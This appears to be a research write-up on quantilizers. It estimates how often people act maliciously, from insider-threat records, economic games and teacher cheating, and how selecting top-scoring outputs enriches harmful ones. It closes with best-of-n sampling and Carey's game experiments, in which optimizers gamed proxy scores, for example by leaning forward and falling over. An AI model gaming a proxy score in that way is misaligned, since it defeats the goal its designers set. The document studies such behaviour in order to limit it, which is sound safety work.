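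*The Resource Exfiltration Project* (Jaros, Rhyner and colleagues, 2025) summarizes research that the US Defense Department first released in 2019. The research covers 83 people arrested after November 1985 and convicted by the end of 2017 of taking the department's documents or other resources without permission. Money was the most common motive, followed by ideology. Jaros and colleagues also warn that employees may retaliate after a setback such as a demotion. Most of the 83 took material for less than two years, typically carrying it out in a bag or briefcase.

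These people don't much resemble Sweden's persistent offenders. Alcohol, drug and money problems were among the least common of the warning signs the government uses to decide who gets a security clearance. This may be partly because people with obvious addictions or debts don't get clearances.

Insiders' motives depend on what there is to steal. Security Magazine's *Refining Insider Threat Profiles* contrasts two studies by the Secret Service and Carnegie Mellon University. Greed was typical of the cases in banking and finance, whereas those in critical infrastructure tended to involve sabotage or an attempt to harm a particular person. Theft is therefore the main concern for a pension fund, while an engineer with a grudge is a greater concern for a power company. The difference matters for a quantilizer because a thief has a reason to make a plan score well, while someone who wants revenge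 may not care about its score.

### Cases without a denominator

The largest collection described here belongs to CERT, a cybersecurity centre at Carnegie Mellon. CERT's *Insider Threat Database Structure* reports more than 700 cases of fraud, sabotage, espionage and theft of intellectual property, each ending in a guilty finding in an American court.

Neither collection can show how common such people are, because the researchers started with known offenders and didn't count everyone else who had the same access. If 1 million people had access to the material that the 83 Defense Department insiders took, about one in 12,000 of them was convicted. If 10 million did, about one in 120,000 was. Nobody knows how many others took something without being caught, so even an accurate count of the people with access would give only a rate of convictions.

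The same gap makes warning signs look more useful than they are. Of the 83 insiders, 65 showed at least one behaviour that threat assessors look for. If 10% of innocent employees did too, an alarm based on these behaviours would flag 65 guilty people and about 100,000 innocent ones among 1 million employees.

Conviction also affects which motives appear in the data. Nearly a quarter of the 83 told someone other than a handler or an accomplice what they were doing, and people who talk are presumably easier to catch. People who leak documents for ideological reasons often want the public to read them, while embezzlers want to go unnoticed. Ideology may therefore be more common among convicted insiders than among insiders in general.

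### Mistakes by people with access

Insiders do a lot of damage without meaning to. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) attributes 8% of data breaches to miscellaneous errors, such as sending a file to the wrong person, and 3% to privilege misuse, in which someone abuses access they legitimately have. The figures were 12% and 7% for 2025, and 25% and 8% for 2024. Errors were therefore about 1.7 to 3 times as common as misuse.

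The insider percentages are shares of all breaches, so they fall whenever outside attacks increase faster than insider breaches. Their decline doesn't show that insiders are becoming more honest or more careful. SpyCloud's *Top Takeaways from the 2026 Verizon Data Breach Investigations Report* says the latest edition covers more than 22,000 breaches, the most so far, and insiders were involved in 12% of them. In the 2024 edition, insiders were behind 35% of breaches, and 73% of those were errors, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals.

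Verizon's percentages are based on counts of breaches, so the proportion of harm due to error could be quite different. An email with one patient's test results and the theft of a million customers' bank details each count as one breach. Deliberate thieves choose what to take, so the average theft is probably worse than the average mistake. But a careless employee can also expose an entire database, and the percentages don't show which kind of breach does more damage overall.

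### From people to actions

A quantilizer samples actions, so the designer has to convert a rate per person into a rate per action. Suppose each financial adviser makes ten recommendations a day, 250 days a year, or 25,000 in ten years. If 7% of advisers make exactly one dishonest recommendation in that time and the rest make none, the malicious share of recommendations is 7% divided by 25,000, or about 2.8 in a million.

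The true malicious share could be much higher. One entry for excessive trading might cover 100 trades, and perhaps nine in ten abuses are never discovered. Together, these two corrections would raise the share a thousandfold, to 0.28%. Counting only the entries that mention fraud would then lower it by a factor of about 12. In the worst case, a quantilizer that keeps the top 1% of actions would draw malicious ones at 100 times the malicious share, which is 0.028% of draws at the original figure and 28% at the higher one.

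The answer also depends on what counts as one action. If the system draws a plan for a whole year's work, what matters is the share of years in which an adviser does something dishonest, which is 0.7% in the original example. In the worst case, 70% of the selected plans would be malicious. If the system instead draws each recommendation separately, only 0.028% of draws are malicious in the worst case, but it makes 2,500 draws a year, for an average of 0.7 dishonest recommendations. A small share per action therefore keeps the number of dishonest recommendations low only if the system acts rarely. A system that serves as many clients as 100 human advisers would average 0.7 dishonest recommendations a year even if it imitated them exactly, without any ranking.

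Dishonest acts also cluster in particular situations. An adviser gains little by lying to a client who is moving $200 between two index funds, but could gain much more by lying to a confused widower who asks where to put his life savings. If only one recommendation in 500 offers a chance to cheat, and all the dishonesty occurs in those, the malicious share there is 0.14%, and it is zero everywhere else. A quantilizer draws from what people would do in the situation it is in, so its designer needs the rate for the tempting situations. That rate can't be calculated from occupational records, because nobody records the times an adviser could have cheated a client and didn't.

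## Laboratory experiments: how many people harm others when they can

A laboratory experiment can show how often people pass up a chance to do harm, because the researcher gives every participant the same opportunity and sees what each one does. A callous person who has never had access to anyone's savings may have the same clean record as a kind person, but the two may act differently when each can destroy a stranger's money by pressing a button.

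### Paying to burn other people's money

Zizzo and Oswald (2001) ran the first well-known experiment of this kind, reported in *Are People Willing to Pay to Reduce Others’ Incomes?* Their 116 participants, mostly students, sat in groups of four behind screens and bet on random draws for ten rounds. Two people in each group, chosen by the alphabetical order of their surnames, got 30% more to bet with and later a large gift. After the gift, the favoured players had about £11 on average and the others about £6, and everyone could see how much each player had.

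Each player then decided, once and anonymously, how much of the others' money to destroy. Destroying £1 cost between 2p and 25p, depending on the session, and nobody could profit from it. In the main sessions, 62.5% of players paid to destroy other people's money, and the average player lost 48.7% of their earnings this way. The price had no clear effect on whether people did it. Some players may have misunderstood the rules, but when the researchers added a spoken explanation, 58% of those who seemed to understand the game still destroyed others' money.

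Many of these players had motives other than malice. If they had all been malicious, a quantilizer based on human behaviour would be hopeless. The less favoured players mainly targeted the undeserved gifts, which suggests envy or a sense of fairness. Some of the favoured players expected to lose their money, so they attacked first. One explained that he or she "knew I was going to be fried by the other players".

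Zizzo's *Fear the Evil Eye* describes a later version that carried out only one randomly chosen player's decisions, so nobody had a reason to worry about what the others were doing. Almost half of the players still burned money. About three-quarters of the players took at least as much from richer players as from poorer ones, so resentment of inequality probably explains much of the remaining burning.

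### Harm that nobody can trace

In *The Pleasure of Being Nasty*, Abbink and Sadrieh (2008) removed the inequality. They put 40 Dutch students into fixed pairs and paid them to rate magazine advertisements, with pay that varied at random but was equal on average. After each round, each student could destroy up to 80 cents of the other's pay at no cost to themselves. Students who had earned less than their partner's expected pay were no more destructive than the others.

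In the open version, students saw exactly how much their partner had destroyed, and 8.5% of decisions were destructive. In the hidden version, a random amount of each student's pay also disappeared, so victims usually couldn't tell whether their partner was responsible, and the rate rose to 39.4%. These are shares of decisions over eight or ten rounds, and a few persistent students could account for many of the destructive ones. Students in the open version had to fear retaliation, so the gap doesn't show how much of their restraint was due to conscience.

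In *The Moral Costs of Nastiness*, Abbink and Herrmann (2009) dealt with this by having each pair play only once, giving both players the same amount of money, and making them pay to destroy the other's. In one version, the money might also disappear by chance. According to *The Dark Side of Human Decision-Making*, a review of such games by Jeon and Mago (2026), 10% of participants destroyed money without this cover and 25.8% did with it. Retaliation was impossible in both versions, so the most likely explanation is that people feel less guilty when chance might have done the same damage.

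Groups can also hide who chose to do harm. In *Nastiness in Groups* (Bauer, Cahlíková and colleagues, 2024), 4% of Slovak students who decided alone paid to destroy a stranger's money. When students were in groups of three and a secret random draw determined whose choice counted for the group, 13% chose to destroy it. The rate was 7% if the other members could see each choice, and 2% if the three had to talk and agree. Hidden group decisions had the same effect in a nationally representative sample of 4,243 Slovak adults. A pension fund that collects 1,000 anonymous plans and picks one at random hides its planners' choices in much the same way.

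Hiding the act may not always make people more destructive. Staněk, Krčál and Čellárová (2025), in *Money burning is driven by reciprocity rather than spite*, ran open and hidden versions with 300 students and found no significant difference. Their experiment had a 93% chance of detecting an effect as large as Abbink and Herrmann's. Karakostas, Tran and Zizzo (2025), in *Experimental insights on antisocial behavior*, combined 95 studies with 24,086 participants and found that people destroyed money less often when other participants could see them, but the result was only marginally significant.

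### Spite or self-defence

Across all those studies, participants destroyed someone's money in about 30% of the decisions where they could. The rate ranged from 14% in games about cooperation to 60% in games about feuds. An average over such different games is weak evidence of how many people are malicious, particularly since many who destroy money expect their partner to do the same. In Abbink and Herrmann's open version, 86% of those who destroyed money expected this.

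The simplest way to remove this fear is to let only one of the two players destroy anything. Jeon and Mago describe four experiments that did this, with destruction rates of 0%, 4%, about 11% and 15.5%. The two experiments with the lowest rates also had versions in which both players could strike, and whoever struck first disabled the other. In those versions, the rates rose to 78% and about 50%.

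Staněk and colleagues sorted students by motive. Each student played the ordinary game, in which both partners decide at the same time and destruction is free. Later, they said what they would do if a partner had destroyed their money and if the partner had not. At a point that varied between sessions, each student could also destroy money belonging to a richer person who had no power over them. Destroying this person's money would fit a dislike of inequality, but not a wish only to punish hostility.

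| When the student would destroy money | Share of students |
|---|---|
| Never | 45.3% |
| Only if the partner had done so | 45% |
| If the partner had done so, or to reduce inequality | 6% |
| Always | 1.7% |
| Inconsistent answers | 2% |

Five of the 300 students were consistently spiteful, and they scored lower than the rest on a questionnaire about empathy. Because the number is so small, the true share could plausibly be from about 0.5% to 4%. These five were a minority of the roughly 26 students who destroyed money in the ordinary game.

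The second row of the table may matter more to a designer than the fourth. About 53% of students would destroy money if they all faced a hostile partner, compared with about 2% if they all faced a peaceful one. Staněk and colleagues don't count retaliation as antisocial, but a quantilizer that copied it would still do the damage, and might do it to someone who had never attacked. If a fund's planners believe that rival funds are spreading rumours about it, the fund could therefore get many more harmful plans than we would expect from the number of spiteful planners.

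### Lying about a die

Nobody in these games gains by doing harm, so they are weak evidence about embezzlers. Experiments on cheating are more relevant. In *Lies in Disguise* (Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi, 2013), participants roll a die in private and report the result. A report of one to five pays that many Swiss francs, and a six pays nothing. The researchers can't tell whether any particular person lied, but they know that honest people would report a six one time in six. If only 6.5% of reports are sixes, about 39% of participants are honest, assuming that nobody lies to earn nothing.

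The estimate is that about 20% lied as much as possible, claiming a five whatever they rolled, and that most of the rest lied but claimed less than the maximum. If the partial liars always claimed a four unless they had rolled a five, they would gain about 1.67 francs each on average, compared with 2.50 for the full liars. The full liars would then account for about 42% of the money gained by lying. Violent convictions in Sweden are far more concentrated among a few people.

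The mixture of full and partial liars depends on the task. *The Truth About Lies* (Gerlach, Teodorescu and Hertwig, 2019) combined 565 experiments on dishonesty and found that a similar share of people lie about dice rolls as about how many number puzzles they have solved, but that those who lie about dice exaggerate considerably more. This may be because a very high puzzle score looks more suspicious than a lucky roll.

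Most of these experiments involve a few dollars, and people differ in how they respond to higher stakes. In *Does Everyone Have a Price?*, Hilbig and Thielmann (2017) had the same people play for different amounts, some over €100. Some never cheated, and others cheated for almost any reward. A third group cheated more as the reward grew, while a fourth, called "small sinners", cheated less. An average over everyone can hide these changes because they partly cancel out. A pension fund has more to fear from the third group, because someone in it who stays honest when €2 is at stake might still cheat for $1 billion.

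Lying to get a few francs from a university's research budget is also far from malicious, and many participants may think of the lie as part of the game. The results are better evidence about how many people will bend a rule for money than about how many would ruin a pensioner financially.

### Cruelty and power

Some people seem to enjoy hurting others, and Buckels, Jones and Paulhus (2013) tried to observe this directly in *Behavioral Confirmation of Everyday Sadism*. They asked 71 participants to choose among four unpleasant tasks: killing bugs, helping to kill them, cleaning toilets or putting a hand in ice water. Just over a quarter chose to kill, which meant dropping live bugs into what looked like a grinder, though a hidden barrier protected the bugs. People who scored high on sadism were more likely to choose this task, but some of the others who chose it may have disliked toilets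 and cold water more.

A second experiment let participants blast an innocent opponent with loud noise. When this was easy, participants who scored high on sadism or the dark triad traits tended to be more aggressive. When they first had to do a boring task to earn the chance, only the sadists were willing to do it. The task therefore separates people who hurt others when it takes no effort from those who will work for the chance. The second group is more worrying in a position of trust, where serious fraud may take months of preparation.

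In *Leader Corruption Depends on Power and Testosterone*, Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues (2015) made some participants leaders who decided how much they and their followers earned. Leaders could raise their own pay through choices that reduced the group's total. In an experiment with 478 people, leaders abused their position more when they had more power, through either more followers or more options to choose from. In a second experiment, people who scored higher on honesty behaved better at first, but power still worsened their behavior over time.

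If this result holds outside the laboratory, a base distribution built from people with little power will understate how often people would do harm with the access an AI system has.

### Ordinary people under orders

Many social psychologists have argued that the situation matters far more than character, and that ordinary people will do serious harm if an authority tells them to or gives them a good enough reason. The most famous evidence comes from Stanley Milgram's experiments at Yale in the early 1960s. Milgram told participants that they were helping with research on learning and had to give another person an electric shock for each wrong answer, increasing the voltage each time. The other person was an actor who received no shocks.

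In the version Milgram published in 1963, 26 of 40 men continued to the highest shock level, 450 volts, while an experimenter urged them on. In another version, described in his 1974 book *Obedience to Authority*, participants chose the voltage themselves, and one of 40 went to the maximum. Milgram recruited both groups from the general public, so a difference in character is unlikely to explain the gap between 65% and 2.5%.

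If this view is right, there is no fixed share of malicious people that a designer could measure once and rely on. Suppose the pension fund's trustees tell the planners to hide a large loss from pensioners, supposedly to prevent a panic, and 65% comply. A system that imitates the planners exactly would choose a harmful plan 65% of the time, before any ranking. Selection could raise this to at most 100%, an enrichment of about 1.5, so most of the danger would come from the base distribution. The planners might feel terrible about it, as many of Milgram's participants did, but a system that copies their actions would still hide the loss. But the trustees could prevent most of this harm by not giving the order, without replacing any planners.

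Haslam and Reicher (2012), in *Contesting the "Nature" of Conformity*, argue that Milgram's participants kept giving shocks because they identified with the experimenter and believed in the value of the research. They point out that the prompt most like an order, which told participants they had no choice, was the least effective. On this account, people are more likely to do harm for a cause they accept than because someone commands it. A planner who would refuse an order to deceive pensioners might deceive them if convinced that the lie would protect them.

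Perry, Brannigan and colleagues (2020) report in *Credibility and Incredulity in Milgram's Obedience Experiments* that participants who were more convinced that the shocks were painful tended to stop at lower levels. Their evidence is an unpublished analysis by Milgram's research assistant. Some of the 65% may have continued because they suspected a trick, in which case fewer people would knowingly give a stranger painful shocks than that figure suggests.

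The money games partly support both views. Karakostas and colleagues found that people destroy more when an authority pressures them, and the results for one-sided games show how much fear matters. But people in the same situation behave differently. Nearly half of Staněk and colleagues' students wouldn't destroy money even after a partner had destroyed theirs, and five would destroy it whatever the partner did. Some people seem to do harm unprovoked because of their character, and how many others join in seems to depend largely on the situation.

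### Small stakes and few options

The sums in these games are tiny. Students in Staněk and colleagues' experiment could destroy about €1.15, and some people who would do that as a prank would never destroy anyone's savings. Jeon and Mago describe a comparison of real and hypothetical payments in which real money slightly reduced the amount of destruction but didn't change the overall pattern. This is some evidence that people take the games seriously, but it doesn't show what they would do if the sums were a thousand times larger.

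The games may also exaggerate malice because they give participants little else to do. When Bauer and colleagues let 3,349 Slovak adults help the other person as well as harm them, fewer chose harm than in the standard game, although other differences between the experiments could explain this. Jeon and Mago cite another study in which giving participants a second activity significantly reduced destruction, which suggests that boredom is partly responsible. A fund manager has many alternatives to harming clients, so games in which the only active choice is destructive probably overstate how often people choose harm in ordinary working decisions.

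Relying on students, if anything, understates how many people harm others. Karakostas and colleagues found more destruction in field experiments than in laboratories. Among livestock herders in Namibia, for example, 40% of those from areas with poor grazing destroyed a partner's money, compared with 23% from better areas. Few of these people resemble the professionals a designer might want an AI to imitate, and nobody has shown that the rates for students or herders apply to fund managers.

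Participants' suspicion is harder to correct for. Economists generally forbid deception in their experiments, partly so that participants will believe the instructions, while psychologists often use it. Participants may feel free to be cruel if they doubt that the victim exists, or may behave unusually well if they suspect a hidden test of character. Gerlach and colleagues found less dishonesty in experiments that used deception, which fits the second possibility.

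No ethical experiment can give participants a real chance to cause a catastrophe, so we can't directly measure how many people would take it. Such people may also be too rare to appear reliably in samples of this size. If one person in 1,000 would cause a catastrophe given the chance, an experiment with 300 participants has a 74% chance of including none of them.

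## Whether harmful people and dishonest acts score well

How well the plans of the pension fund's malicious planners score matters more than anything else about those planners. Ranking removes their plans if they are poor, but if they look the most profitable, keeping only the top 1% could make them up to 100 times as common.

Most of the research is on whether callous or manipulative workers get better results than others. Much less of it is on dishonest acts, although a quantilizer samples acts rather than people.

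### Dark traits and job performance

People with dark traits seem to do their jobs about as well as everyone else, or slightly worse. In a 2012 meta-analysis, O'Boyle and colleagues found that the correlation between job performance and each trait in the dark triad was between −0.1 and zero. People who scored higher on these traits also did more to harm their employers. A 2019 meta-analysis by Landay, Harms and Credé found that people with more psychopathic traits were slightly more likely to become leaders, and slightly less effective as leaders.

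Whether psychopathic people score well may depend on how they are scored. Babiak, Neumann and Hare (2010) assessed 203 American managers and executives, who are also included in the meta-analysis of how common psychopathy is. Colleagues tended to rate the more psychopathic managers higher for charisma and presentation, including strategic thinking and communication, but lower for responsibility and accomplishments. A fund might therefore favour psychopathic planners if it scores planners on how persuasively they present their plans, but might not if it scores them on past results.

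In investing, people with dark traits seem to get worse results. Ten Brinke and colleagues estimated these traits in 101 hedge fund managers from their behaviour in recorded interviews, then compared the estimates with the managers' returns from 2005 to 2015. Managers rated more psychopathic earned lower returns. Interviews are an uncertain way to judge character, but this result fits poorly with the popular idea that ruthlessness makes people good at finance.

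### Why averages say little about the top

A quantilizer with *q* = 1% keeps only the top-scoring 1% of the people these correlations describe. If psychopathy and performance both follow bell curves and have a correlation of −0.1, the most psychopathic 1% of workers make up about 0.5% of the top 1% of performers, so selection halves their share. With a correlation of +0.1, they make up about 1.9%, so selection nearly doubles their share. These changes would be modest, but the estimates depend on the bell-curve assumption.

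Suppose instead that 100 of 10,000 planners are malicious. Ninety of them write plans that score half a standard deviation below average, and the other ten write plans that score three standard deviations above it. The correlation between malice and score is then about −0.015, which most studies couldn't distinguish from zero. Yet all ten of the high-scoring plans reach the top 100, so malicious people write 10% of the top plans despite being 1% of the planners. These ten people barely affect the correlation because they are only 0.1% of the sample.

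There is some reason to expect a mixture like this. *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (Althaus and Baumann) argues that the most dangerous malicious people are callous and manipulative but not impulsive, with enough charm, intelligence and self-control to avoid detection. Such people can easily fake their answers to questionnaires, so a study that relied on questionnaires would count the ten best malicious planners as honest high performers. Malice would then appear to hurt performance even more than it does.

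Althaus and Baumann also suggest that malicious people may be overrepresented among business, military and political leaders. This could mean that they do well when organisations choose whom to promote, or just that they want power more and so compete for it more often.

None of the studies of dark traits shows conclusively how those traits relate to performance among the top performers. For example, one sample had 101 hedge fund managers, so its top 1% is one person.

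### Workers who broke the rules

Housman and Minor (2015), in *Toxic Workers*, identified toxic workers by what they did rather than by their personalities. They used data on about 50,000 hourly workers in front-line service jobs at 11 companies. According to *Entrepreneur*, they counted workers as toxic only if a company had fired them for violations such as sexual harassment, violence or fraud.

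Palmquist's *One Bad Apple Spoils the Company* reports that toxic workers finished tasks much faster than their colleagues but did not do them better. A company that ranked its staff only by the number of tasks completed would probably find disproportionately many toxic workers near the top. Measuring quality as well might prevent this.

These workers were still costly overall. HR Dive reports that a company saves $12,489 by avoiding a toxic worker and gains $5,303 by hiring a superstar, defined in the study as someone in the top 1% for productivity. Toxic workers also tended to describe themselves in job assessments as strict about following rules. A score based on what applicants say about their own honesty could therefore favour some toxic workers.

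The study can identify only the workers whom a company caught and fired. Managers may be slower to fire someone who gets a lot done, in which case the misbehaving workers who kept their jobs were even faster. On the other hand, managers may watch the fastest workers most closely. Toxic workers were faster on average, but an average doesn't show how many of them are in the top 1%.

Harassing a colleague presumably doesn't help anyone serve customers faster. If toxic workers really are faster, some other trait, such as overconfidence or indifference to quality, probably explains both the speed and the misconduct. The link between dishonesty and high scores is more direct when the dishonest act itself raises the score.

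### Teachers who changed the answers

Jacob and Levitt (2002), in *Rotten Apples*, looked for teachers and administrators who cheated for their students on standardized tests, for example by changing wrong answers to right ones. They had question-by-question answers from students in grades 3 to 7 of Chicago's public schools from 1993 to 2000. The data covered more than 40,000 classes, counting each year separately, and each class took one reading test and three maths tests.

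The method looks for two signs of cheating. One is a large gain in scores that doesn't last, since students whose teacher corrected their answers haven't learned anything. Jacob and Levitt ranked each class's gain from 0 (the smallest) to 1 (the largest), then ranked the same students' gain in the following year, and calculated

(this year's rank)² + (1 − next year's rank)².

A class that makes larger gains than 95% of other classes one year but only 10% of them the next gets about 1.71 out of a possible 2.

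The other sign is a strange pattern of answers. Jacob and Levitt first predicted how each student would answer each question, using the student's background and their scores in earlier and later years. They then ranked classes on four measures:

- how unlikely the most surprising block of identical answers was
- how similar the students' answers were overall
- whether the answers were much more similar on some questions than on others
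- whether students got hard questions right and easy ones wrong, compared with other students who had the same total score

In one suspected class, more than half of the students gave the same answers to nine questions in a row. The class made 1.7 years' worth of progress in one year, compared with an average of 0.9, and its average score fell the year after.

An honest class can show either sign by chance, so Jacob and Levitt estimated how often one would show both. Among classes whose answers were only slightly unusual, 3.8% were in the top 5% for scores that jumped and fell back. Among classes whose scores were only slightly unusual, 2.6% were in the top 5% for suspicious answers. If the two signs are unrelated in honest classes, about 0.1% of those classes should show both. More than 1% of all classes did, and they took the excess as their estimate of cheating.

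An estimated 1.1% to 2.1% of classes cheated on any given test, and 3.4% to 5.6% cheated on at least one of the four, depending on the thresholds used. The version published in 2003, Jacob and Levitt's *Rotten Apples*, argues that the true rate is probably higher. When the researchers altered real answer sheets, changing three consecutive answers for a quarter of the class, their method caught the change only 4% of the time. Test scores vary so much from year to year that a small amount of cheating is hard to detect.

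### Choosing the top 5% of classes

Suppose a school system wants to copy its best teachers, so it picks at random from the 5% of classes with the largest gains. Jacob and Levitt sorted the classes with the largest gains by how suspicious their answers were. This avoids most of the circularity of counting detected cheaters, since a large gain is part of what gets a class detected. In the table, each class counts once for each test it took.

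| Suspiciousness of answers | All classes | Top 10% by gain | Top 5% by gain | Top 1% by gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most suspicious 1% | 1% | 5.3% | 8.9% | 21.4% |
| Next 4% | 4% | 9.8% | 12.7% | 21.2% |
| Next 15% | 15% | 18.7% | 20.2% | 20.1% |
| Next 30% | 30% | 25.3% | 23.7% | 17.3% |
| Least suspicious half | 50% | 40.9% | 34.5% | 20.0% |

For every 1,000 results, the 50 with the largest gains include four or five of the ten results in the most suspicious 1%, compared with an average of 0.5 expected by chance. If the school system keeps only the ten largest gains, about two of them come from this group and another two from the next most suspicious 4%. The share of suspicious classes therefore rises as the selection gets stricter.

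Students' results the following year help show how much cheating there was, since suspicious answers alone aren't proof. Among the top 5% of classes by gain, students in the least suspicious half kept 82% of their extra progress the following year, while those in the most suspicious 1% kept only 15%. (The paper's table labels these figures as the share lost, but its text and arithmetic show they are the share kept.) If honest classes keep 82% of their extra progress and cheating classes keep none, about 82% of the most suspicious 1% cheated, along with 58% of the next most suspicious 4%.

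Cheating in those two groups alone would account for about 15% of the selected classes. Applying the same calculation to the less suspicious groups raises the figure to about 27%. So about seven to 13 of the 50 results the school system selects would be fraudulent, compared with 11 to 21 of the original 1,000. If the starting share is the higher estimate of 2.1%, the enrichment is about 7 to 13, and the maximum possible at this cutoff is 20. For the top 1% by gain, the same method gives a cheating share of roughly 30% to 38%.

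This calculation is crude. It may overstate cheating, because a lucky class might have both unusual answers and a gain that doesn't last. It also treats the least suspicious half as entirely honest, so it would miss a skilled cheat who left no pattern. But the data would have to be very misleading to reverse the conclusion that cheating is much more common among the classes with the largest gains than among classes in general. Most of the classes with large gains still appear to be honest.

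If the school system ranked classes by their final scores instead of their gains, it would probably select fewer teachers who cheated, because cheating was more common in classes that had done badly the year before, and a class can gain a great deal and still have mediocre results. But it would also tend to select teachers whose students were already doing well.

### Taking the test again

The school system later let the researchers help choose classes for a retest, so that they could check their suspicions. *Catching Cheating Teachers* (Jacob and Levitt, 2002) describes the retest, which took place in spring 2002, a few weeks after the original test. Specially trained staff gave it and guarded the answer sheets closely. The 117 classes that took it included some with large gains but ordinary answers, and some chosen at random. The table shows the classes' progress in reading since the previous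 spring, on a scale where a typical student gains about 15 points a year.

| Class | Gain on original test | Gain on retest |
|---|---|---|
| Suspicious answers, large gain | 28.8 | 12.6 |
| Suspicious answers, ordinary gain | 16.6 | 7.8 |
| Ordinary answers, large gain | 20.6 | 21.1 |
| Chosen at random (reading and maths) | 14.5 | 12.2 |

The suspected cheats did better than the teachers who appeared outstanding on the original test, but did much worse on the retest. The staff told students that the retest wouldn't affect them, so some may not have tried as hard, but the small changes in the other classes suggest that this made little difference.

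The retest is strong evidence that the method detects cheating. It isn't evidence of how often cheating teachers reach the top, because the researchers chose the first group partly for its large gains. The second group shows that many don't. Those classes had apparently made about half a year's progress, and cheating raised their measured gains only to slightly above average. A school system that kept the top 5% of classes by gain would discard most of them.

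The retest also shows that with a better score, one based on secure answer sheets, ranking teachers by gain would favour the good ones and push the cheats down, without anyone having to work out who was dishonest.

### When people know the score

Teachers cheated more when the stakes were higher. From 1996, Chicago put schools on probation if fewer than 15% of their students met national norms in reading, and it soon began to hold back students in some grades who scored below a minimum. In classes one standard deviation below average, the probation policy raised the cheating rate on a given test by 0.43 percentage points and the policy of holding students back raised it by about 0.65 points, both large increases on a base of 1.1%. Classes one standard deviation above average, which were at little risk from either policy, showed no significant change.

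The malicious or dishonest share of a base distribution can depend on the score itself. If the pension fund asks for plans and announces that it will rank them by forecast profit, some planners will try to inflate their forecasts. If it ranks old plans that people wrote for another purpose, nobody can have written them to inflate the forecast, although some may do so by accident. A designer who wants to copy human behaviour would prefer data that people produced without the score in mind.

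Pressure to cheat can also come from superiors. *Bad Apples or Bad Orchards*, a study of cheating by educators, finds that large scandals tend to arise when school and district leaders organise the cheating, and that rogue teachers don't explain them. Jacob and Levitt thought that individual teachers were behind most of the cheating they found in the 2002 retests, but at two schools the evidence suggested that administrators were responsible. In a school like that, an answer sheet altered by an ordinary teacher can score just as well as one altered by a malicious teacher.

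### Three relations between malice and the score

In the Chicago case, the dishonesty itself raises the score, as the false rumour could in the pension fund's forecast, so ranking favours such acts. A stricter cutoff favours bolder versions, since changing nine answers raises a class's score more than changing three. The school data are good evidence of how well cheating scores, whatever the motive, but most of the teachers probably wanted to protect their schools or their own reputations and did not want to hurt their students.

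Other malicious people need a high score to hide what they are doing. Palmquist compares toxic workers to a rogue trader at an investment bank, whose supervisors may notice nothing while he is making a profit. A planner who wants to rob the pension fund could copy the best honest plan he can find and add a monthly fee to a company he secretly owns. The fee barely changes the forecast, so his plan ranks just below the original. If all the thieves do this, nearly all their plans could reach the top 10%, and the enrichment would be close to its maximum of 10.

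Hardly any of the evidence covers this possibility. Studies of dark traits average over all callous people, most of whom never attempt anything like this. Housman and Minor's results are compatible with it, but nobody has shown that the fast workers worked fast to hide what they were doing. Records of known frauds don't help much either, because they mostly contain people who failed to hide what they did.

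Some malicious acts do nothing to raise the score. A planner who hates the trustees might propose something that is bound to lose money, just as some participants in the laboratory games gave up part of their own earnings to destroy a stranger's. If the damage lowers the score, these plans rank at the bottom and selection removes them. If it doesn't, and the plans are otherwise ordinary, their share stays about the same. Much of the violence in criminal records is probably of this kind, as is sabotage by angry employees. The slightly negative correlations between dark traits and job performance fit this pattern better than the other two.

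A person can move from one category to another. A planner with a grudge has no reason to care about forecast profit until he learns that the fund will consider only the top 100 plans.

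## Experiments on AI systems that select high-scoring outputs

Researchers can have an AI system produce many outputs, keep the one with the highest score and compare it with the ones they discarded. They can't do the same with people, for example by rerunning a financial adviser's career 100 times and keeping the most profitable version. The comparison lets them measure directly how much selection favours harmful outputs, which hardly any study of people has done. The harm in these experiments is usually an unsafe answer or a simulated collision, so the experiments are better evidence about selection than about malice.

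### A rough substitute for a quantilizer

Most of the experiments use best-of-*n* sampling, which returns the highest-scoring of *n* outputs. If the pension fund draws 100 plans from a very large supply, the best of them has a 63% chance of being in the top 1% of the supply and a 99% chance of being in the top 5%. Best-of-*n* therefore behaves roughly like a quantilizer with *q* = 1/*n*. It is easier to build because the designer doesn't have to find where the top 1% begins.

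Best-of-*n* can only return a plan it draws, and its chance of drawing a given plan in *n* tries is at most *n* times the plan's probability in the base distribution. It therefore obeys the same cap as a quantilizer with *q* = 1/*n*, and the same limit on expected harm. But the quantilizer chooses better plans under that limit. With *q* = 1%, its choice ranks 0.5% from the top on average, compared with about 1% for best-of-100. This is because the quantilizer makes every plan in the top 1% 100 times as likely as in the base distribution, whereas best-of-100 comes close to that increase only for the very best plans and takes 37% of its choices from outside the top 1%.

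Best-of-*n* does better than a quantilizer when the standard is KL divergence from the base model. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that this divergence is at most log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n* for best-of-*n*. With 100 draws the bound is about 3.6, compared with a divergence of 4.6 for a quantilizer with *q* = 1%. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-N Sampling* shows that best-of-*n* achieves essentially the best possible trade-off between KL divergence and how often the selected output beats one from the base model. For a designer who mainly fears rare disasters, the cap on how much selection can multiply an output's probability still matters more than KL divergence.

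The two methods also respond differently to extra computing power. A quantilizer with *q* = 1% can draw a million plans instead of 1,000 and still pick at random from the top 1%, so its guarantee stays the same. With best-of-*n*, each extra draw weakens the guarantee, so a company that draws ten times as many outputs to get better results also makes the worst-case harm ten times as large.

### Three games

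Carey's experiments from 2019 tested quantilizers on recorded human play. The systems were small by current standards, so the results are mainly of historical interest. In each game, Carey gave the AI system a proxy score that differed from the true goal:

| Game | Proxy score | True goal | What the optimizer did | Human games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | How far right the car is | Reach the finish quickly | Stayed on the right-hand hill | 901 |
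| Hopper | How far the robot leans forward | Stay up and move forward | Leaned forward and fell over | 3,835 |
| Video Pinball | Points | Points, minus a penalty for trapping the ball | Trapped the ball between two bumpers | 380 |

To build a quantilizer, Carey ranked the human games by proxy score and trained a neural network to imitate only the top fraction *q*. The methods section lists values of *q* from 0.125 to 0.5, but the published results cover 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.01.

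The quantilizers beat the optimizer in all three games, but they had much less success against a network that imitated all the human games. In Hopper, the quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 did substantially better than imitation, while those with a larger *q* did about the same. In the other two games, the quantilizers did somewhat worse. Carey claims in the abstract that quantilization outperforms the baselines on these tasks, which is true of the optimizers but not of imitation.

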